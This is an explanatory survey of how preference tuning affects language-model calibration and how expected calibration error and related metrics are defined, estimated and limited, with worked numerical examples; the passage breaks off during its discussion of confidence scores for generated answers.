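# Calibration of Generative Models After Preference Tuning, and Its Measurement by Expected Calibration Error

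## Background on generative models, preference tuning and calibration

A generative model produces text, images or other data by sampling from a probability distribution learned from examples. A language model does this for text and assigns a probability to everything it writes. A user or researcher can treat these probabilities as a measure of confidence, a number between 0 and 1 taken as the model's probability that its answer is correct. A model is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at other confidence levels.

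Developers usually tune a language model on people's judgements of which of two responses is better before releasing it as an assistant. This preference tuning tends to make the model more helpful, but it can also make the model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answers are right. After pretraining, the long first stage of training on web text, language models generally give well-calibrated probabilities for the next word. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes it as well documented that later training damages this calibration. The damage is a little puzzling because people mostly prefer true answers to false ones, so one might expect training on their preferences to improve calibration, or at least not to harm it.

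Part of the difficulty is that people judge replies by what they can see. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes how crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. The researchers told the workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. The team then trained a preference model, a second network that predicts which reply a person will choose. On a test question about how US presidential elections work, the preference model strongly favoured a fluent account of the Electoral College over an admission of not knowing, even though the account contained wrong numbers, including a total of 270 electors (there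 are 538).

This was the worst case in the test set, and a human wrote both replies, although the preference model was trained only on model-written replies. The case therefore illustrates a risk but is little evidence of how common the problem is. Still, training a language model to score well with such a preference model would push it towards making polished errors and away from admitting ignorance.

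### How a language model produces text

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. The model then draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until it draws a special token that marks the end. Always taking the most probable token instead is called greedy decoding.

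In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through an example with a four-word vocabulary. The text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the table gives the probability of each possible next word at four temperatures.

| Next word | Logit | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
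| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely word, and a high temperature spreads it almost evenly across the words. Temperature doesn't change their ranking, so under greedy decoding the model would write "all" at every temperature, with a probability anywhere from 0.27 to 0.95. Temperature can therefore change the model's confidence a lot without changing its answers or their accuracy.

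An answer usually runs to more than one token. To get the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, one multiplies the probabilities of its $T$ tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \cdot P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Suppose a user asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*. If the model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.8 and then gives "Darwin" a probability of 0.95 after "Charles", the sequence probability of "Charles Darwin" is 0.76. Longer responses have more factors below one, which makes the product smaller. Ten tokens at 0.9 each, for example, give about 0.35. The product may therefore not be the right measure of the model's confidence. Researchers also use several other measures, including percentages that the model writes in its reply.

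### The stages of training

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token at every position in an enormous body of text. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the four-word example at temperature 1, the loss is about 0.8 if the next word is "all" and about 2.5 if it is "that". The loss falls as the model puts more probability on the actual next token, and it is very large when that probability is close to zero.

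The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

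Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model on example instructions paired with good responses. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so the model learns to imitate these responses token by token. It learns to answer a question, whereas a base model might continue with more questions.

Preference tuning works on whole responses and rewards those that are better than the alternatives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first collect comparisons between pairs of responses and train a reward model on them. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A KL penalty usually keeps the language model close to the reference model, a frozen copy from the start of this stage. Direct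 preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected responses.

The response that raters prefer is not always correct. Lambert points out that it may simply be clearer, safer or less wrong than the alternative, and that sometimes every response is incorrect. Raters also do not always agree on which response is better. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

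A newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For example, if the task is to add up the prime numbers below 20, a program gives a reward of 1 if the response contains 77 and 0 otherwise. For coding tasks, the check is often a set of tests that the code must pass. The reward now depends on correctness, but under a simple scheme like this, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a wrong guess gets the same reward as "I don't know".

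Post-training recipes have grown a good deal since 2022. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the early pattern, used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and some 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. Leading companies no longer publish full details, which makes the open models valuable. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report from the Allen Institute for AI, documents the whole sequence from pretraining to the final reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version was pretrained on 6 trillion tokens, then trained with SFT, then with DPO on about 200,000 pairs, and finally with reinforcement learning on about 105,000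 prompts with no KL penalty.

The order of the training stages also varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes an open model, Apertus 1.5 8B, whose developers put reinforcement learning before DPO, and a branch of Olmo 3 that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. A comparison "before and after tuning" may therefore span one stage or four, and the stages may well affect calibration differently. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that, on identical training data, SFT gave a small model well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

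### Calibration and accuracy

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses the standard definition, under which a fraction *p* of the answers that a calibrated model gives with confidence *p* are correct. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so no one can tell from a single right or wrong answer whether 80% was the appropriate confidence.

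Calibration is also distinct from accuracy. A model that answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and assigns 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated. However, its confidence scores do not help anyone find the 30 errors, because they are the same for correct and incorrect answers.

The model could give the same 100 answers with 90% confidence in half of them, of which 45 are right, and 50% confidence in the other half, of which 25 are right. Accuracy would still be 70% and calibration would still be perfect, but a reader who checked only the 50 low-confidence answers would catch 25 of the 30 errors. Checking 50 answers at random would catch about 15. A model can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. This would happen if it attached 65% to every right answer and 55% to every wrong one, because all the answers at 65% would be right and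 all those at 55% would be wrong.

A model is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are correct, and underconfident when it is lower. For example, a model that answers 100 questions with 95% confidence in each answer and gets 70 right is overconfident by 25 percentage points. Averages can hide these errors, because too much confidence on hard questions and too little on easy ones may cancel out.

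A reliability diagram shows such patterns. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and plot each bin's share of correct answers on the vertical axis against its average confidence on the horizontal axis. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. The model with 95% confidence and 70% accuracy has a single point, well below the diagonal. The model that always gives 70% has a single point on the diagonal, so a model can have a perfect diagram even if its confidence is useless for finding errors. Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual summary measure, reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

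A claim about calibration must specify which event the probabilities refer to. Bai and colleagues checked whether their preference models gave accurate probabilities that a person would choose one reply over another. Models trained only on judgements of helpfulness were very well calibrated, and those also trained on judgements of harm were slightly underconfident. Good calibration about what people will prefer does not guarantee good calibration about what is true, as the Electoral College example shows.

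### Who relies on confidence

The most obvious use of a model's confidence is to help people decide whether to check an answer. Few can verify everything a model tells them about a drug dose or a court case. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research in which people tended to act on wrong answers that sounded confident and to double-check right ones that sounded hesitant. Such readers usually see only the text, not the token probabilities, so they rely on the confidence that the wording conveys.

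Automated systems can use a model's confidence directly. Suppose an operator lets a model answer alone whenever its confidence is at least 90%, and passes everything else to a person. If the model is calibrated, no more than about one in ten of the automatic answers will be wrong. If tuning has since raised its confidence without raising its accuracy, more answers will clear the threshold and a larger share of them will be wrong, but the system will not detect this. Raising the threshold might fix the problem, but only if tuning has preserved the ranking of answers by confidence. The stakes are higher for agents, in which a model acts over several steps, because an undetected mistake in one step affects the next.

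Researchers also depend on language models' confidence, often without checking it, when they use the models to grade other models or write training data. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that a poorly calibrated grader distorts rankings, while a poorly calibrated generator passes confident errors on to the next model. Yet developers seldom publish calibration measurements. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no measurement of calibration, although OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had included one.

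## How expected calibration error is defined and estimated

When researchers report calibration, they usually report expected calibration error. The calculation starts from a list of answers, each with a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1 and a mark $y$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The arithmetic is the same however the confidence was obtained.

### The definition and the binned estimate

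ECE is the average distance between a model's confidence and the true chance that it is right at that confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|P(y=1 \mid c) - c|\,\big]$$

The term $P(y=1 \mid c)$ is the share of correct answers among all answers the model would give with confidence $c$. The expectation weights each confidence by how often the model uses it. ECE is zero only if the model is calibrated.

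Nobody can compute this directly from a test set. A finely graded confidence such as 0.8137 may turn up only once, and the share of right answers at that value is then either 0 or 1. Researchers therefore group answers with similar confidence into $B$ bins and compare averages:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ECE}} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ is the share of those that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ is their average confidence. Papers use "ECE" for both the true quantity and this estimate. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) prefer to read the E in the binned version as "estimated".

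Suppose a model answers 100 questions and its confidences fall into three bins.

| Answers | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.45 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.105. The model's average confidence is 0.775 and its accuracy is 0.67, which also differ by 0.105. The two are equal because no bin is underconfident. If 13 of the first 20 answers had been right instead of 9, that bin would have been underconfident by 0.20. ECE would have risen to 0.145, while the difference between average confidence and accuracy would have shrunk to 0.065. ECE therefore doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, and a rise in ECE after tuning is evidence of overconfidence only if the signed difference or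 the reliability diagram also shows overconfidence.

Some papers square the gaps before averaging them, which gives large gaps more weight. In the example, the squared error is 0.014 and its square root is 0.119. All three numbers come from the same answers, so a reader has to know which formula each paper used before comparing their figures.

### Different quantities with the same name

Confusion also arises when a model spreads its probability over several options, as in a multiple-choice test. Suppose a model always gives 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others, and the 0.97 option is right 67% of the time. Suppose also that neither the probabilities nor the accuracy depends on an option's letter. Each of the other options is then right 11% of the time on average.

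| Quantity | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Top-answer (confidence) ECE | Probability of the chosen option with how often that option is right | 0.30 |
| ECE over all options | Probability of every option with how often it is right, all in one pool | 0.15 |
| Classwise ECE | The same, but for one letter at a time, then averaged over the letters | 0.15 |
| Maximum calibration error | The largest gap in any bin, here for the chosen options | 0.30 |

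The second figure is half the first because three quarters of the pooled probabilities are small and have gaps of only 0.10. With more options, the small probabilities dilute the average even more. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, point out that huge numbers of tiny probabilities can keep larger gaps from showing in the score, and they suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01. Other researchers add up the options' gaps instead of averaging them, which would give 0.60 for the same model.

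Classwise ECE and ECE over all options differ when a model favours some letters. Suppose that among options to which the model gives a probability of 0.4, those labelled A are right 30% of the time and an equal number labelled D are right 50% of the time. The pooled gap between confidence and accuracy is zero, but each letter has a gap of 0.10. Nixon and colleagues found a large effect of this kind on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They adjusted a classifier's confidences with histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy that its bin had on separate data. ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.015, but a version computed class by class fell only from 0.224 to 0.181.

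Maximum calibration error is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, rather than the weighted average of the gaps. *Understanding Calibration of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Classification*, a 2023 paper, recommends it for safety-critical uses. In the 100-answer example, the maximum calibration error is 0.15. It does not depend on how many answers the worst bin holds, so a single wrong answer with confidence 0.85, alone in its bin, would raise it to 0.85.

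A stricter standard than any of these requires the whole list of probabilities to match the true chances. Binning is impractical here because the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of options. Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko (2022), in *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator*, instead take a weighted average over answers with similar lists of probabilities. Top-answer calibration is less strict and is the most common notion in recent papers, according to Gruber and Bach (2024) in *Optimizing Estimators of Squared Calibration Errors in Classification*. It is also the natural one for free text, which has no fixed list of options.

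The same abbreviation can refer to different metrics. "MCE" means maximum calibration error in the medical imaging paper, but in Kumar, Liang and Ma's *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) it means marginal calibration error, their term for classwise calibration error.

### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, report that researchers usually use 10, 15 or 20 bins and have not agreed on how many to use or where to place them. Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same length. Equal-mass bins divide the answers, sorted by confidence, into groups of the same size.

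Equal-width bins work poorly when confidences cluster, as they usually do. Nixon and colleagues note that neural networks tend to be so confident that one or two bins typically contribute most of the ECE. If 900 of 1,000 answers have a confidence above 0.9, ten equal-width bins put all 900 in the top bin and an average of about 11 in each of the others. Ten equal-mass bins would divide the 900 among nine bins, but the remaining 100 answers, with confidences anywhere from 0 to 0.9, would all fall into one bin.

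Roelofs and colleagues compared the two binning schemes on artificial test sets whose true calibration error they could calculate. They generated these sets from smooth curves fitted to the confidences and accuracies of ten image classifiers. Equal-mass bins gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins for every binned method they tried. The advantage was larger on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs on which the classifiers were very confident, than on ImageNet, where confidences were more spread out. Equal-mass bins are therefore the better default for an overconfident model, although equal-width bins remain common practice.

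### Why the estimate can be too low or too high

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a wide bin. Suppose a bin from 0.9 to 1.0 holds 50 answers at 0.91, all of them right, and 50 at 0.99, of which 45 are right. The first group is underconfident by 0.09 and the second is overconfident by 0.09. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so it contributes nothing to ECE.

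Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. They also showed that for any choice of bins there is a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. Such cases are contrived, but the effect also appears in ordinary models. They recalibrated an ImageNet classifier on 20,000 images, used 5,000 more to set equal-mass bins and measured the error on another 25,000. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but measuring with finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. These figures use squared gaps, but the same happened with ordinary ECE.

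Small bins have the opposite fault, because they create gaps by chance. If each of $n$ answers has a chance $p$ of being right, the share that turn out right varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The average distance from the centre of a bell curve is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, standard deviations. A perfectly calibrated model therefore has an expected gap of about

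$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.8, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.04 and differs from 0.8 by about 0.03 on average. With 25 answers in the bin, the average gap would be about 0.06. ECE takes the absolute value of every gap, so chance gaps in different bins don't cancel. In the earlier example with 100 answers in three bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.05 on average.

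When the true gap is large, chance makes the measured gap too big about as often as too small, and the errors largely average out, so it doesn't follow that half of the 0.105 in that example is noise. The errors can't average out when the true gap is zero, because any deviation then counts as error. Roelofs and colleagues found that the upward bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. If the base model is well calibrated and the tuned model is not, chance therefore inflates the base model's ECE more, and the measured difference understates how much calibration worsened after tuning.

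Detecting a small calibration error takes more answers than many test sets provide. In a simulation by Roelofs and colleagues that allowed a 5% false-alarm rate, detecting a true calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500 answers, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable.

More bins reduce cancellation but increase noise, so the best number of bins grows with the size of the test set. ECE figures are easiest to compare when they are computed from the same number of answers with the same binning.

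### Correcting for chance

If one works with squared gaps, the effect of chance has a simple form. On average, the squared gap in a bin equals the true squared gap plus $p(1-p)/n$. Kumar and colleagues took up a correction from weather forecasting that estimates this extra term and subtracts it in each bin:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left[\big(\mathrm{conf}(b)-\mathrm{acc}(b)\big)^2 - \frac{\mathrm{acc}(b)\,(1-\mathrm{acc}(b))}{n_b-1}\right]$$

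In the 100-answer example, the correction subtracts 0.8 × 0.2 / 49, or about 0.0033, from the squared gap of 0.0225 in the bin at 0.95. The bin at 0.45 has no gap, so its corrected value is negative, about −0.013. This negative value is necessary because a gap of exactly zero is itself partly luck. The total falls from 0.0143 to 0.0075, and its square root falls from 0.119 to 0.087.

Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of answers needed grows in proportion to the number of bins for the uncorrected estimate, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of bins for the corrected one. On CIFAR-10, they measured a classifier's calibration error on 7,000 images and then estimated it from smaller samples. The corrected estimates were much closer, especially with few images or many bins. The subtraction does not correct for gaps that cancel within a bin. For ordinary ECE, which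 uses absolute rather than squared gaps, they offer only a heuristic correction, which did well in experiments but has no proof.

Roelofs and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which chooses the number of bins from the data. Their method starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more until a more confident bin has lower accuracy than a less confident one, then goes back one step. They reason that accuracy should rise with confidence, so a dip is probably noise. On realistic simulated classifiers, this method had about 30% less bias than the subtraction method, though the subtraction method did better on perfectly calibrated ones. The researchers also used calibration error to choose among three recalibration methods for ten classifiers, and they picked the best method seven times with the new estimate and three times with the standard one. However, their argument that accuracy rises with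 confidence applies to models trained to maximise the likelihood of the data, so the assumption needs checking for preference-tuned models, which are trained differently.

### Smoothing instead of binning

Even the true ECE, free of any sampling error, can jump when confidences change only slightly. A model that gets half of its questions right and has a confidence of exactly 0.5 in every answer has an ECE of zero. If its confidence rises to 0.501 for the right answers and falls to 0.499 for the wrong ones, ECE jumps to 0.499, because every answer at 0.501 is right and every answer at 0.499 is wrong. Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues (2024) analyse these discontinuities in general in *How Flawed Is ECE?*. With binning, the result depends on where the bin edges fall. In this example, ten equal-width bins have an edge at 0.5 and give 0.499, while fifteen put both confidences in the same bin and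 give zero.

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, remove the edges. For each answer they take the residual $y - c$, which is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. At every point $t$ on the confidence scale they then average the residuals, giving most weight to answers whose confidence is close to $t$. The weights $K_\sigma$ follow a bell curve of width $\sigma$, which they reflect at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls off the scale. The last step is to add up the absolute values along the scale:

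$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_\sigma(t, c_i)\,(y_i - c_i)\right| dt$$

Widening the curve never increases the result, so exactly one width $\sigma$ equals the result it produces. This value is the SmoothECE, and a computer can find it by binary search. The user does not have to choose a number of bins, and the amount of smoothing grows with the error.

The main support for this method is a bound proved by Błasiok and Nakkiran. Let $d$ be the distance to calibration, the smallest average change in confidence that would make the model calibrated. SmoothECE always lies between $d/2$ and $2\sqrt{d}$. In the example with 0.499 and 0.501, moving every confidence to 0.5 changes each by only 0.001, so $d$ is at most 0.001 and SmoothECE cannot exceed about 0.063.

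In one of their illustrations, ECE with 15 bins was 0.161 and SmoothECE was 0.138, with an uncertainty of 0.016. Their other demonstrations include image classification, solar flares and rain in Finland, but the true error is unknown for these data sets, so neither measure can be checked against it. They consider bins reasonable for the Finnish forecasts, which were all multiples of 10%, so each forecast value could have its own bin. Bins suit a model that writes its confidence in round percentages for a similar reason.

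Smooth ECE is also the name of an unrelated measure, described in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), that uses a fixed width of 0.01 and smooths the outcomes instead of the residuals.

### Measuring error by how much recalibration helps

A newer approach measures calibration error by how much a model's confidences could be improved using only the confidences themselves, since such improvement is possible if the model is miscalibrated. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) turned this approach into an estimator of ordinary ECE.

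They divide the answers into five parts and use four of them to fit a recalibration function $\hat g$, which maps each confidence to a better one. The default function combines temperature scaling with a set of decision trees that correct what is left. They then apply the function to the fifth part, repeat the process so that each part has its turn, and average

$$\mathrm{sign}\big(\hat g(c) - c\big)\,(y - c)$$

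over all the answers. Only the sign of the correction matters. The function has to get right whether a confidence is too high or too low, but not by how much.

In the 100-answer example, suppose the function correctly lowers the confidences of 0.70 and 0.95. Those bins contribute 0.030 and 0.075, and the bin at 0.45 contributes nothing whichever way the function moves it, so the total is 0.105. If the function wrongly raised the confidence of 0.70, that bin would contribute −0.030 and the total would be 0.045. Because a mistake can only lower the expected result, the estimate is on average no higher than the true error, whereas random variation raises the binned estimate. The same procedure can also divide the error into overconfident and underconfident parts, which ECE does not distinguish.

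Berta and colleagues tested the method on the predictions of 176 two-class and 168 multiclass classifiers for tabular data. They replaced the real outcomes with random ones drawn from a fitted calibration curve, so they knew the true error. For ordinary two-class calibration error, most methods that use the same outcomes for fitting and measuring overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of V-ECE. V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the true error and was more accurate than SmoothECE, although SmoothECE estimates a slightly different quantity.

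However, plain ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was statistically tied with the default V-ECE on this task. Top-answer calibration is a two-class problem, since each answer is either right or wrong, so plain ECE with equal-mass bins may be good enough for most work on language models. V-ECE was clearly better at measuring the calibration of the whole list of probabilities. The benchmark contained no language models, and many of its two-class classifiers were well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, so it provides little evidence about the large errors that some tuned models show.

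### Confidence intervals

A single ECE figure does not show how much it would change with another set of questions. Researchers usually estimate this with the bootstrap, drawing many random samples from their test answers, recomputing ECE for each and reporting the spread as an interval. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that such intervals contain the true value less often than they should, particularly when the calibration error is small.

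Their replacement applies to the version of ECE with squared gaps. Within each bin, they multiply the residuals of every pair of different answers and average the products. Chance errors in different answers are independent, so they do not inflate this average as they inflate a bin's squared gap. If all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, this method gives the same result as the subtraction that Kumar and colleagues used.

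The width of the interval is harder to determine, because an error in the measured gap changes the square less when the true gap is near zero. If the true gap is 0.10 and the measured gap is too high by 0.01, the square rises from 0.0100 to 0.0121. If the true gap is zero, the same error raises the square only to 0.0001. Sun and colleagues therefore derived separate formulas for calibrated and miscalibrated models. They build the interval from the formula for miscalibrated models, cut off any part below zero, and add the value zero if the estimate is small enough for a calibrated model to have produced it. Taking the square root of both endpoints returns the interval to the usual, unsquared scale.

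They proved that the interval's coverage approaches its nominal level as the test set grows, if accuracy changes smoothly with confidence and the number of bins grows at a suitable rate. In their experiments, the interval was also shorter than those from two other general-purpose methods. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with perfect calibration, but this is weak evidence for it when the test set is small.

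### What ECE leaves out

The most basic limitation of ECE, which better estimation does not fix, is that it doesn't measure how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. If the model in the 100-answer example gave every answer a confidence of 67%, its overall accuracy, its ECE would fall from 0.105 to zero, but its confidence would no longer help anyone find the errors.

For this reason ECE is not a proper scoring rule. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting true probabilities. If a forecaster knows that the true probabilities in the three bins are 0.45, 0.70 and 0.95, reporting them gives an expected ECE of about 0.05 on 100 answers, purely through chance. Reporting the average, 0.775, for every answer would reduce the expected ECE to about 0.03, even though it hides what the forecaster knows about the differences between bins.

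The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A right answer at 0.95 costs 0.0025 and a wrong one costs 0.9025. Gruber and Bach trace the idea of a calibration error to Murphy, who showed in 1973 how to split this score into parts. When all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, and $a$ is the overall accuracy, the split is

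$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \tfrac{n_b}{N}\big(\mathrm{conf}(b)-\mathrm{acc}(b)\big)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \tfrac{n_b}{N}\big(\mathrm{acc}(b)-a\big)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The calibration term is the squared version of ECE. Resolution, which some authors call sharpness, measures how far the accuracy of the bins differs from the overall accuracy, so it is high when confidence separates good answers from bad. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. For the 100-answer example, the terms are 0.014, 0.020 and 0.221, which give a Brier score of 0.216. The model that always gives 67% has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score is 0.221. The miscalibrated model therefore has a slightly better Brier score, even though its ECE is worse.

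The other metric commonly reported with ECE is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, which ECE does not measure. It cannot detect overconfidence, because it stays the same if every confidence rises but the order does not change.

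Two more models show why both are necessary. Each answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Model A has a confidence of 0.80 in every answer. Model B has a confidence of 1.00 in 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.60 in the other 50, of which 25 are right.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Errors among the 50 most confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 15 (on average, since all are tied) |
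| Model B | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 5 |

Both models are overconfident by 0.10 at every confidence level, but an operator who acted only on the more confident half of the answers would see three times as many errors with model A as with the other. Lowering every confidence score by 0.10 would calibrate both models and leave this difference unchanged.

Some researchers therefore show resolution alongside calibration. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) presents a diagram that shows both, and reports that two recalibration methods were much harder to compare with SmoothECE plots, which omit resolution.

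A tuned model that gets more answers right can have a better Brier score even if its calibration is worse, because the score's uncertainty term depends on accuracy, which often changes after tuning. This term is 0.21 at 70% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%.

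## Which probability counts as a model's confidence in a generated answer

ECE needs a confidence and a correctness label for each answer. In a multiple-choice test, the model assigns a probability to every option, and an answer key shows which option is correct. For free text, both the confidence and the label have to be obtained indirectly. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and a model writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.3, "The capital is Paris" with 0.15 and "Lyon" with 0.05. The most likely reply has a probability of only 0.5, but the replies that mean Paris have a total probability of 0.95.

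Researchers turn such replies into a confidence in several ways. The table applies six of them to the answer "Paris". The values for the option letter, P(True) and stated confidence are invented, and the rest follow from the probabilities above.

| Score | Value | The event it is a probability of |
|---|---|---|
| Option-letter probability | 0.90 | The model picks the letter for Paris, given that it picks one of the four letters |
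| Sequence probability | 0.50 | The model writes exactly "Paris" |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.50 | None, since it is an average over tokens |
| Semantic confidence | 0.95 | A newly sampled reply means Paris |
| P(True) | 0.85 | The model answers "True" when asked whether "Paris" is correct |
| Stated confidence | 0.99 | None that anyone computes from the model's probabilities, since it is a number in the text |

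Only P(True) and stated confidence come from asking the model about correctness. The other four scores describe what the model tends to write. Using them as confidence assumes that the answers a model is more likely to write are also more likely to be right, which may or may not be true of a given model.

### Probabilities of letters and strings

When a test has lettered options, the answer is a single token. If B is the letter for Paris, the model might give B a probability of 0.72 and the other three letters 0.08 in total. The remaining 0.20 would go to tokens such as "The", which begin some other kind of reply. Renormalising removes these other tokens:

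$$c_{\text{letter}} = \frac{P(\text{B} \mid x)}{P(\text{A} \mid x)+P(\text{B} \mid x)+P(\text{C} \mid x)+P(\text{D} \mid x)} = \frac{0.72}{0.80} = 0.90$$

*Know When You're Wrong* reports that this normalization improved AUROC by up to 33% on classification tasks. However, the normalized value shows only how probable an option is relative to the others. It would still be 0.90 if all four letters had a tenth of these probabilities, and the four values add up to one even if every option is wrong.

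Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's pretrained models on many multiple-choice tasks. The largest models were well calibrated when the prompt listed lettered options and they had to give only the letter. Calibration was worse when they had to write out the chosen option in full or when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. The researchers would not expect calibrated probabilities from a model that isn't given the options, because it could divide its probability between two wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

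Sequence probability, the product of the token probabilities, has this problem. Suppose the model's probabilities on each of 100 questions follow the same pattern as on the question about the capital of France, and its most likely reply is right on 95 of them. Its confidence is 0.50 and its accuracy is 0.95, so its ECE is 0.45. The model looks badly underconfident only because its probability is split among several phrasings of the same answer.

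Length-normalised probability reduces the penalty for long replies by taking the geometric mean of the $T$ token probabilities:

$$c_{\text{norm}} = P(y \mid x)^{1/T}$$

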